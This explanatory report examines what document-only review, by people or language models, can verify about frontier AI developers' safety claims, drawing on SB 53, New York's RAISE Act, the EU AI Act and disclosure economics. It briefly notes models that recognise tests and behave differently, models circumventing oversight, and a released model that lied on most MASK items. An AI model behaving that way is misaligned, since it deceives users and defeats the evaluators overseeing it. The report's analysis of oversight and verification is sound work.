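# What document review can and cannot verify about frontier AI developers' safety claims

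## The documents, their readers and three questions the text leaves open

Frontier developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the limit of current capability, publish safety policies, test results and arguments about risk, and they report to governments when something goes wrong. Regulators, journalists and researchers depend on these texts because they seldom see anything else, and they increasingly use language models to read them. Document-only review means judging a developer's safety claims solely from text the developer supplies, whether a person or a language model does the reading. It is cheap, and anyone can do it with the published texts. How much it can establish depends partly on what the law requires developers to write down and whom they must show it to.

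### Four kinds of document

A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do at set thresholds. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. The developer writes the framework, posts it on its website and revises it from time to time.

A system card, which some companies call a model card, is released with a model and describes how the model was tested, its risks and its safeguards. The developer writes the card, largely from tests its own staff ran, though many cards also describe work by outside evaluators.

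Risk reports have a wider scope. Developers periodically write them to make a case for how much risk their models pose, and they may cover models that only the developer's own staff use. Developers often issue a full version to a small group of readers and a redacted one to the public.

An incident report describes a single event, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it turns inputs into outputs). The developer files the report with a government agency, and the public does not normally see it.

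### What companies must publish and file

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in plain text, covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It places heavier duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The act deals with catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The definition covers three ways a model could contribute: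 helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

The act requires a large developer to publish a safety framework on ten listed subjects, comply with it and review it every year. The developer must publish the revised framework and a justification within 30 days of a material change. With each new frontier model it must also publish a transparency report, and a system card can serve as one. The report must summarize the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The act does not require the developer to publish its test questions, transcripts or scoring method.

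A large developer also sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal deployment, meaning the use of a model inside the company that built it. It does this every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries and the incident reports the office receives are exempt from the state's public records law. Developers may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years.

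SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and its management and, for large developers, about compliance with their own frameworks. It exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. So a company whose testers honestly underestimated a model could, on the face of it, publish a wrong number without breaking the law. A large developer also violates the law if it fails to follow its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. A September 2025 California State Assembly committee analysis lists the good-faith exception and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million among the amendments to the bill.

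A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* objected that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. The mandatory summaries limit that incentive for large developers, but it probably still discourages them from disclosing more than the law requires.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and on March 27, 2026 signed amendments that align it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Much of the two laws' wording is identical, including the ban on false statements and its good-faith exception. The amended text (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*) has small differences that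 affect what a reader will find. It requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, whereas California's law requires a description of how the developer "approaches" it. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement that identifies their owners and contacts, and renew it every two years. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the filings and may write rules that require further reporting. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Illinois has also enacted frontier AI legislation, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

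Companies give European regulators much more than they have to give the public. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate the models, assess and mitigate their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. In practice, these are the most capable models on the European market. The duties have applied since August 2, 2025. Providers may show compliance by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). A company that signs the code must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, an unredacted copy of its framework within five business days of confirming it. By the time a model goes on the market, the company must also give the office a Model Report, which combines much of what a system card and a risk report contain. Only national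 security law can justify redactions in the report.

The Model Report must include every evaluation result relevant to understanding the systemic risks and explain how the company ran and scored the tests. It must also describe elicitation, the effort made to bring out a model's best performance in a test, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The company must provide more samples if the AI Office asks. The public may get much less, because signatories publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risk and may remove sensitive commercial information, according to the code's text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

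The Commission could not enforce these duties until August 2, 2026. Since then, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains, it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, it can fine a company for supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", intentionally or through negligence. California's and New York's bans on false statements have no equivalent to "incomplete", and negligence is a lower standard than bad faith. But the phrase appears in the clause on responses to the Commission's formal requests, so it is less certain how far it applies to a report that a company files unprompted.

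### The reasoning behind "trust but verify"

Legislators who want to regulate frontier AI have little public evidence to go on, and the companies hold most of what exists. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, call this an evidence dilemma. Regulating too early may lock in measures that do not work, but waiting too long leaves people exposed to serious harm. They describe SB 53 as a way to produce the missing evidence. The act relies on developers, who have much of the technical expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Government bodies are supposed to verify their claims. The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom had commissioned and which the legislature cites in the act's findings.

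The first half of the formula is much more developed than the second. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by an advocacy group, says the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement must rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The statute requires developers to publish and file information and protects certain employees who speak up, but it does not provide for audits. An earlier draft provided for annual third-party audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers follow their own safety protocols, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

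California has since moved partway back toward the idea. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), the state now has a law creating a voluntary class of government-credentialed auditors, and in September 2026 Newsom ordered agencies to draft recommendations on mandatory independent verification. As of mid-November, no California law required a developer to undergo an audit. Singer and colleagues themselves write that the state needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. For now, a California official who wants to verify a claim starts with the developer's text, as everyone else does.

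### What an automated reader does

That text is long, and few officials are available to read it, so it is appealing to hand the first reading to a language model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study in which the policy group Pour Demain judged the AI Office's projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The first reading has four steps.

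It begins with extraction, in which the language model goes through the document passage by passage and turns each checkable statement into a short record of the AI model, test, result, conditions and date. "The model solved 12 percent of the tasks without internet access" yields a record, while "We take safety seriously" is too vague to check and yields none. The record must keep the words "without internet access", because a result can mean something quite different without its conditions. A careful setup therefore stores the exact wording and page with each record, so that a person can check the extraction.

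Next the program matches the records against a list of required elements. SB 53 supplies a ready-made list for frameworks. A large developer must describe its approach to:

- industry standards and best practices
- thresholds for dangerous capabilities
- mitigations
- review before release or extensive internal use
- third-party assessment
- updates to the framework
- security of unreleased weights
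- response to incidents
- internal governance
- risks from internal use, including a model that circumvents oversight

For each item, the program returns a passage, a partial match or nothing. A match shows that the developer addressed the subject, but not that it did so well, because one vague sentence on governance may be enough to count as a match.

In the third step, the program compares the old and new versions of the framework section by section and lists changes, such as a threshold that moved from 15 to 20 percent, a "will" that became a "may", or a commitment that disappeared. Software does this well, even in an 80-page document where people tend to miss changes. SB 53 calls for a published justification of material changes and the European code calls for a changelog, so a change without a stated reason is easy to flag.

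In the last step, the program looks for contradictions by pairing records that concern the same thing, within one document and across several. If a developer promises outside testing before every release in its framework, but its system card mentions no outside tester, the program lists the pair for a human to check. Many of these pairs turn out to be harmless, for instance because the two passages describe different versions of a model. The rest can be valuable, because when two statements cannot both be true, at least one is false.

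Agreement among the documents proves much less, because every input to the four steps came from the same company. If the company copied the same mistaken figure into three documents, the figure will pass all four steps.

### One number, worked through

Take an invented case. A developer releases a model and reports in the system card that it scored 12 percent on a test of dangerous capability, say the ability to break into computer networks unaided. In its framework the developer has set a threshold of 20 percent, above which it must add safeguards before release. The card concludes that the model needs none. A reader with nothing but the documents can confirm the following:

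- The developer states a score of 12 percent and a threshold of 20 percent, and the conclusion follows from the two.
- The threshold in the card is the one in the framework, and earlier versions show whether the developer has recently raised it.
- The arithmetic holds. If the card reports 18 solved tasks out of 150, that is indeed 12 percent.
- The test was large enough for the conclusion, as far as chance goes. With 18 successes in 150 tasks, a standard 95 percent interval runs from about 8 to 18 percent, which stays under the threshold. Three successes in 25 tasks also make 12 percent, but there the interval runs from about 4 to 30.
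- The card includes, or lacks, the summaries that the law requires.

This work is useful, and a company that fails on any of these points should explain why. But all of it only compares statements with other statements.

To know that the score is right, a reader would have to see how the developer got it. The number of attempts alone can determine whether the model crosses the threshold. Suppose the model had a 12 percent chance of success on each try at a task. If it went from one try per task to two independent tries, the share it would solve would rise from 12 percent to 1 − 0.88², or about 23 percent, which is over the threshold. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so a second try would usually add less, but a reader who does not know how many tries the testers allowed cannot tell how much less. The reader would also need to know which tools the model had, whether the testers used the version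 that went on sale, and whether the model recognized that it was being tested and behaved differently (researchers call this evaluation awareness). Checking all this takes the transcripts, the scoring code and preferably the model itself.

The five random samples in the European code help a little with this. If one transcript in ten were scored wrongly, a reviewer reading five samples would miss the problem 59 percent of the time. With thirty samples, the reviewer would miss it only 4 percent of the time, so the AI Office's right to ask for more is important.

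A reader would need dated records to know that the developer followed its policy. The developer may promise in its framework to run the test before extensive internal use as well as before release, but the card will seldom show when employees began working with the model. Test logs would show the timing. Minutes or approval records would show who saw the result and what they decided, and the settings of the running system would show whether the safeguards described in the card are in operation. European signatories must keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and give the AI Office the evidence if it asks, but nobody has to publish that evidence.

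The remaining possibility is that the developer has a stronger model that it has not released. The card describes only one model, so it could be accurate even if another model that would score 40 percent were already in use inside the company. SB 53 requires a public transparency report only when a developer deploys a model, which it defines as making the model available to a third party, so a model that only employees use does not require one. The Office of Emergency Services may receive a summary of that model's risks, but the public cannot read it. To rule out such a model, someone would have to examine the company's training runs, use of computing power and internal deployments, or hear from people who work there.

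Two different properties are at stake. Correctness is whether what a document states is true. Completeness is whether a document leaves out anything it should contain. A false score is a failure of correctness, and an unmentioned model or incident is a failure of completeness. Breaches of policy can be either, since a company may wrongly assert that it complied or simply not mention that it did not. Document-only review leaves three questions open:

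- Are the reported test results true?
- Does the company do what its policy says?
- Do models or incidents exist that no document mentions?

### Access beyond the text

Beyond documents, the most limited access an outsider can have is black-box access, which means sending inputs to a model and seeing only its outputs. Paying customers have roughly this, and it is enough to rerun some tests on a released model. White-box access means being able to inspect or modify a model's weights and internal activations, the values it computes while producing an answer. For example, an assessor with white-box access can retrain a model to stop refusing dangerous requests and then measure what it can do. Both kinds of access mainly help check whether test results are true, and only for the model the assessor can access.

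The other two questions are about the company, so the relevant access is to its records and staff. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that public information rarely reveals the precise conditions of a test, or whether a company softened or withheld unfavorable findings. They want auditors to interview staff and to see training processes, governance records and the allocation of computing power, as well as model internals. Some of this is possible for an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside a developer for a period with access to internal systems and staff. But the developer may have a redaction right, the contractual power to remove information from an outsider's published findings.

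## Theory: what a reader can infer from an interested party's statement

A developer that publishes a safety claim usually gains if readers believe it. Economists have studied this situation since around 1980, mostly in sellers, managers and borrowers, and four of their results apply closely to safety documents. The results differ largely because they rest on different assumptions about whether the writer can lie and what the reader can find out.

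### Claims that nobody can check

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows a fact and a receiver who must act on it. The sender can send any message, true or false, without penalty, and the receiver cannot verify it. Economists call this cheap talk. Each side knows what the other wants. In equilibrium, where neither side could gain by behaving differently, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the fact lies in.

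Suppose a model's risk could lie anywhere from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. A regulator wants restrictions that match the risk, and the developer wants them 0.1 lower. Exact reporting cannot last, because if the regulator believed each number, a developer whose model had a risk of 0.5 would report 0.4. The regulator would learn to add 0.1, and the developer would then report an even lower number.

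A system with two broad categories can be stable. "Low" covers risks up to 0.7, and the regulator responds with restrictions of 0.35, the average risk in that range. "High" covers the rest and brings restrictions of 0.85. A developer with a risk of exactly 0.7 would like restrictions of 0.6, which is halfway between the two, so it has no preference between the categories. Developers with lower risks prefer "low" and those with higher risks prefer "high".

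Crawford and Sobel also show that a statement conveys more information when the two sides' preferences are closer. In this example, a gap of 0.01 would support as many as seven categories, while a gap of 0.25 or more would leave only one, so the statement would convey no information.

In the invented case of a developer that reports 12 percent against a threshold of 20, a reader who cannot check anything should infer at most that the score is low. If the developer wants to release the model whatever the true score is, the reader cannot infer even that, because a developer with a failing score would report the same figure. A company that fears a disaster from its own model shares some of the regulator's interest, so its report is somewhat informative, though probably not reliable to the nearest percentage point.

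### Why silence can give a developer away

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) study senders who may withhold information but cannot lie. Grossman's example is a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box holds at most 100 apples and that the seller knows the exact number. If the seller promises "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If the seller promises nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. So the seller does best to state the true number, whatever it is, a result economists call unraveling.

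Milgrom proves a general version in a few lines. A seller can always disclose everything, so he never has to accept less than the price he would get with full disclosure. But buyers who reason correctly are right on average, so sellers as a group cannot get more than their goods are worth. Since no seller gets less than his full-disclosure price and sellers on average get no more, each seller gets exactly that price.

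This reasoning would make document review a powerful way to check safety claims. Suppose the developer cannot lie and everyone knows it ran the test. If it reports a score "below 20 percent", readers should assume the score is just below 20. If it leaves the test out, they should assume the worst possible score.

However, these results assume that buyers have two abilities that a reader of a system card lacks. Grossman's buyers can verify the seller's statement afterward at no cost. Milgrom points out that his buyers can in effect also verify the statement "I have reported everything I know".

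*Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) explains that unraveling can also fail when the reader has only a few possible responses, as when a regulator either permits a release or demands safeguards. Suppose all scores from 0 to 100 percent are equally likely, and the regulator permits release if the expected score is at most 20. If a developer truthfully states that its score is "no more than 40," the expected score is 20, and the regulator permits release. A developer with a score of 5 gains nothing by being more precise, so one with a score of 35 can make the same statement and get permission without revealing that its score is above 20.

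Disclosure may also be costly for innocent reasons. Details of a bioweapons test might help an attacker, for example, so a gap in a card does not necessarily conceal a bad score. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) finds that full disclosure remains possible as long as the cost never exceeds the value implied by the worst information, although equilibria with partial disclosure may also exist.

### Evidence the reader does not know about

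Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the company's future earnings. One of his answers is that investors do not know whether the manager has any such information, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) gives the general lesson of this line of work, which is that unraveling fails when the reader is unsure how much evidence the sender has and the sender cannot prove a lack of it.

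A small calculation shows how much this matters. Score each possible test result from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), all equally likely, and let p be the probability that the developer has a result at all. A developer with a result publishes it if it is better than the impression that silence would leave. The silent developers are therefore a mixture of those with no result, whose expected score is 0.5, and those with a result below some cutoff x, who average x/2. The cutoff is the point at which publishing and silence leave the same impression:

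x = [(1 − p) × 0.5 + p × x × (x/2)] / [(1 − p) + p × x]

The solution is x = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p)), which gives these figures:

| Chance that the developer has a result | Results it would withhold | Share of silent developers that are hiding one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | the worst 41% | 29% |
| 75% | the worst 33% | 50% |
| 99% | the worst 9% | 90% |

The sender discloses more as p, the probability that it has evidence, rises. *Selective Disclosure in Overlapping Generations* (2026) describes Grossman and Milgrom's result as the limiting case in which the sender certainly has evidence.

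Tests on released models can come close to that limit. If a developer promises a named test before every release, readers know that a result should exist, and its absence is suspicious. Frameworks do not always include such a promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that one developer kept discretion over which evaluation results to share with governments and did not commit to publishing its evaluation reports. SB 53 has since required large developers to provide summaries for new models.

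Dye's condition usually holds for unreleased models and unreported incidents. An outsider rarely knows whether a company has a stronger model internally, and a company without one has no document that would prove that it has none. Under SB 53, in the text that AGORA reproduces, giving outsiders a model does not count as "deploying" it if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, so that does not trigger a public report either.

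The theft of a model's weights is a "critical safety incident" under the act only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer's silence could mean that no weights were stolen, that they were stolen but no one was hurt, that the developer never noticed the theft, or that it filed a report the public cannot see. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report on incidents, but the information will be anonymized and aggregated, so readers will not be able to tell which developers had incidents.

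The sender may also influence what evidence exists. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) studies senders who secretly choose what to learn. A developer that expects a bad result from a test can skip it and then truthfully report that it has no evidence of danger.

Some disclosures let readers know that evidence exists without revealing it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a contract under which a developer could block publication of an outside assessor's findings but would still have to disclose the purpose and dates of the assessment. Readers could then draw their own conclusions from the developer's refusal to publish the findings.

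### Which claims to check

Checking can establish facts that a reader cannot infer from a party's silence, but it costs money. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considers two parties, only one of whom can see how a project turned out. The other can learn the outcome only through a costly audit. Townsend assumes that an audit never errs and that the two agree in advance when one will take place. If the rule for audits is fixed, the best contract looks like a loan. The borrower pays an agreed sum, and the lender audits him only if he reports that the project did too badly for him to pay.

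The reports worth checking are thus the ones that excuse the reporter from an obligation. These are reports of bad news in Townsend's example, but reports of good news in safety testing. If a score above 20 percent triggers extra safeguards, a developer that reports 25 percent has to pay for them and has little reason to invent the score. A developer that reports 12 percent avoids that cost, so a regulator with a small budget should spend it on checking passing results.

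Investigations often start from a visible failure. In September 2026, California's Attorney General subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The department's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) reports that he sued in November, alleging that the company had misled the public and knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards. A subpoena can reach records that readers of a system card don't see, but this one came after the incident.

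Most releases come with passing results, and auditing all of them would be expensive. Townsend shows that random audits can do better than a fixed rule, because the threat of an audit deters lying even though most results are never audited. In his model, audits can be rarer when the consequences of lying are worse.

### How far one check moves a suspicion

Suppose that 10 of 100 developers conceal a failing result, and that all 100 publish the same reassuring text. Under Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, a reader compares how likely the text is if a developer is concealing a failing result with how likely it is if the developer is not. Here the text is equally likely either way, so after reading it the reader should still put the chance of concealment at 10 percent.

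Now add a check that exposes concealment 60 percent of the time and never accuses an honest developer. It catches 6 of the 10 concealers. The other 4 get a clean result along with the 90 honest developers, so the chance that a developer with a clean result is concealing something is

(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 1) = 0.04 / 0.94, or about 4.3 percent.

A second clean check of equal power would lower the probability of concealment to about 1.7 percent if it were independent of the first. If both checks had the same blind spots, for instance because both auditors relied on logs that the developer selected, the second might barely lower the probability. If the first check also flagged 5 percent of honest developers, only 57 percent of the developers it flagged would be concealing something, so a flag should lead to further inquiry before any penalty.

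With the same numbers, a check exposes a concealer in 6 cases out of 100, so a check that costs $2 million is worth buying if exposing one concealer prevents more than about $33 million in harm. If exposure always prevented the harm, the check would be worth buying even if only one concealed result in twenty led to $1 billion in damage, SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe.

### Detection, penalty and gain

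Checks can also discourage concealment. A developer that cares only about money will conceal a result if the gain is greater than the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty. With a 60 percent chance of detection and SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million for one violation, the expected fine is $600,000.

A developer of Anthropic's size illustrates the possible gain. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.3 billion a week. Suppose a failing result would delay a release by a week and cost the company 1 percent of that week's revenue. Concealing the result would then be worth $13 million, more than twenty times the expected fine. The true gain would be smaller because some of that revenue would go on costs, but it would have to be about twenty times smaller before the fine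 alone could deter concealment.

Even if detection were certain, it would not be enough, since the fine would still be only $1 million. The state would have to prove 22 separate violations for the expected fine to match the gain, and the act does not explain how to count violations. The good-faith exception further lowers the odds of a fine, because the Attorney General could discover a false statement and still lose the case.

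The calculation is different in the European Union, where the Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. For a company with revenue of $17 billion a quarter, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion. If the Commission imposed that fine in full, a chance of detection below 1 percent would be enough to deter the company.

Companies also fear losses other than fines. If exposure cost the developer a further $21 million in lost customers, departing staff and lawsuits, concealment would no longer pay, even under SB 53. That is roughly 0.1 percent of one quarter's revenue, so bad publicity may well deter more than the fine does. But publicity also depends on detection, and document-only review will seldom detect a result that a developer has carefully kept out of its documents. If the chance of detection were 1 percent, the total loss would have to reach $1.3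 billion to deter concealment. The 60 percent figure also assumes an auditor with no incentive to overlook problems, which field experiments in other industries have shown cannot be taken for granted.

### When the text itself is evidence

The Bayesian example is too pessimistic when lying is costly, because it assumed that concealers write exactly what honest developers write. Cheap-talk models treat lies as free and disclosure models rule them out. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* covers the cases in between, which include most safety claims. An executive who signs a statement under threat of prosecution has more to lose than the writer of a blog post, so readers can reasonably give the statement more weight. How much more depends on the size of the threat. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, adds a channel in which misreporting is costly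 and finds that the model approaches pure cheap talk as the cost becomes small. For a company with billions in revenue, an expected fine of $600,000 is probably small enough to leave its statements close to cheap talk.

Details are also informative if someone may check them later. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which a third party can measure, with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world. "Our model is safe" resembles the boast. "The model solved 18 of 150 tasks, with one attempt each" is closer to the diamond's weight, because a former employee, a court or an outside tester might contradict it. Missing details can be revealing for the same reason. In *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), the hidden fact is the age of an observation. Senders certify fresh observations and stay silent about sufficiently stale ones.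 A test result without a date or model version deserves similar suspicion.

When nobody can verify quality directly, Grossman suggests a warranty against some visible failure. A developer could, for instance, promise to withdraw a model if outside testers got a score above the threshold. An honest developer would risk little by making that promise, but one that had hidden a 40 percent score would risk having to withdraw its model. The promise would work only for models that outsiders can test.

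Agreement among several documents can also be evidence, provided that false accounts are harder to keep consistent than true ones. Suppose a developer's documents share 20 details, and that a developer concealing something has a 5 percent chance of contradicting itself on each, while an honest one has a 2 percent chance of doing so through carelessness. The chance of at least one contradiction is then 64 percent for the concealer and 33 percent for the honest developer. If the reader initially puts the probability of concealment at 10 percent, finding a contradiction raises it to about 18 percent, and finding none lowers it to about 6 percent. Finding none is therefore nearly as good as the clean check above, but only if the concealer contradicts itself more often than the honest developer. A concealer can remove that difference by checking its drafts before publication.

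### What cheaper reading changes

Automated reading makes it affordable for a regulator to check consistency across every framework, card and filing from every developer, where a human team might manage only a sample. But developers can use the same tools to remove contradictions before anyone outside sees the text. Documents written for different readers at different times are harder to make consistent, because the developer cannot revise those it has already filed.

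The larger benefit of language models may be that they let a regulator demand more evidence. Milgrom also analyzed a buyer who can take in only k of the seller's N pieces of data. The seller reports the k most favorable, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest one reported. An official who has time to read only 50 of 10,000 test transcripts is in the same position if the developer chooses the 50. If a language model did the first reading, the official could ask for all 10,000 and would no longer depend on the developer's selection.

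But the official has to know that there are 10,000. Milgrom suggested studying concealment by making N a random number that the buyer cannot verify, though he did not pursue that case. Officials usually face that case with frontier developers. Using a program to read more pages faster does not change this, because the pages contain no independent count of the models running inside a company or of the incidents its staff have logged.

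## Studies of published documents: what reading them has revealed

Several groups have systematically read frontier developers' documents and published scores. Researchers at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) covers a wider range of disclosures, including where training data comes from. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies in six domains, including current harms and governance. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) used language models to do the scoring in *AI Transparency Atlas*.

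| Study | Sample | Criteria | Scorers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* | 12 frameworks | 65, weighted | Researchers | 8% to 34%, median 18% |
| *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* | Company disclosures | 100 | Researchers | Average of 40 out of 100 |
| Future of Life Institute | 9 companies | 37 in 6 domains | Expert panel | C+ to F |
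| Mamirov and colleagues | Documentation of 50 models | 23 subsections, weighted | Language models | Best 80%, most below 60% |

SaferAI's researchers took their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have managed risk for decades, so low scores were likely. A company that adopted the best provision from the twelve frameworks for each criterion would score 54 percent. The researchers published a quotation and a reason for each of their 780 scores, so readers can see exactly where they disagree. They also disclosed that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

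Scores have fallen in both indexes. The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024, partly because the 2025 edition added indicators and companies. In the AI Safety Index, four companies' grades have dropped since the previous winter and only Meta's has risen. The three leading companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, got their best grades for information sharing, and no company got higher than a D+ for existential safety.

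Scores from different studies are hard to compare. Mamirov and colleagues gave xAI 80 percent, ranking it among the best-documented developers, but it scored 16 percent in SaferAI's study and got an F in the AI Safety Index. Mamirov and colleagues measured how much of a checklist xAI's documentation filled in, whereas SaferAI looked for firm commitments.

### What earned the points

One of SaferAI's criteria is whether third parties will repeat the tests of a developer's safeguards. Anthropic scored highest, at 50 percent, because it had committed to sharing evaluation materials publicly, which would make replication easier. OpenAI got 25 percent for a commitment to work with outside testers if it considered this necessary and good third-party testing was available. The other ten companies got 10 percent or nothing. SaferAI read only the frameworks, so it did not check whether Anthropic had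 shared the materials or whether anyone had repeated a test.

xAI lost points on the same criterion by changing its wording. In February 2025 it committed to having outsiders try to break its safeguards. In the August version it wrote only that it "may" give vetted outsiders unredacted copies of its publications. Its actual testing might have become better, worse or stayed the same.

The Transparency Index similarly rewards disclosures. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI a point for naming its web crawler, GPTBot, and explaining how website owners can block it. Someone would have to look at a website's traffic logs to find out whether the crawler complies with the block.

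A score therefore measures what a company has promised or disclosed, and its conduct can be better or worse than that. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. Another company may have strong internal practices and write little about them. SaferAI also gave credit for having a threshold without judging whether it was low enough to catch a dangerous model. Its researchers write that assessing quality would require internal documents and data on how well safeguards work. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has had access closer to this for some of its reviews of risk reports.

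None of the twelve companies had committed to letting external evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. All of them therefore scored zero on this criterion, which affects every outside check.

### Language models as scorers

Language models can do this kind of reading very cheaply. Mamirov and colleagues used them to score the documentation of 50 models for less than $3 in total. A keyword search would have worked poorly, because they found 947 different section names in the documentation of five frontier models and 100 others, including 97 for usage information. But their scores are based on a consensus among language models, which may share blind spots.

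When researchers have compared language models' scores with people's, the two have agreed poorly. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026) had a language model and three people rate how closely pairs of policy documents matched on topics such as red-teaming. The people mostly agreed with one another, but the model's scores differed from theirs by an average of 1 to 2 points on a five-point scale. That is a large error, since scoring every item a 3 would never be off by more than 2 points. The paper recommends using the system to draft summaries and flag differences for people to review.

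*MetaGAI* (2026) reports even weaker agreement about the quality of model cards and data cards (which describe datasets). Two people graded the same 100 cards, and their scores had a correlation of 0.44, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Scores from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, had a correlation of 0.19 with one person's scores and 0.09 with the other's, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers concluded that no single language model should act as judge and used several together.

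The modest agreement between the two people suggests that the task itself is part of the problem. "Does this card name an outside evaluator?" has a definite answer, unlike "Is this section good?" Language models are probably more reliable at finding passages than at grading them.

### What a careful reader can catch

Anyone who reads a published framework can show that it lacks something. In SaferAI's study, nine of the twelve companies had written nothing about how they would identify previously unknown risks, and seven had written nothing about internal audit. The median score for measures against losing control of a model was 6 percent.

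Comparing versions of developers' safety frameworks reveals weakened commitments. Google DeepMind named three internal councils that would review decisions in version 2 of its framework, then replaced them with an "appropriate governance function" in version 3. It also removed the example of a doubling in the pace of AI research from one of its thresholds, and now allows itself to weigh a model's added risk against what competitors have already released. SaferAI found no clear justification for these changes. Other developers may be doing the same, since Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute found the largest companies weakening key commitments.

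In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally and explained the decision at length. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, wrote that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", but he did not think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable calls. Gallagher quotes him in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which reports what the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, has found by comparing companies' policies with their releases.

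Some of those findings are direct conflicts between a developer's stated rule and its releases. In August 2025 xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lies more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time on that test. xAI answered that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

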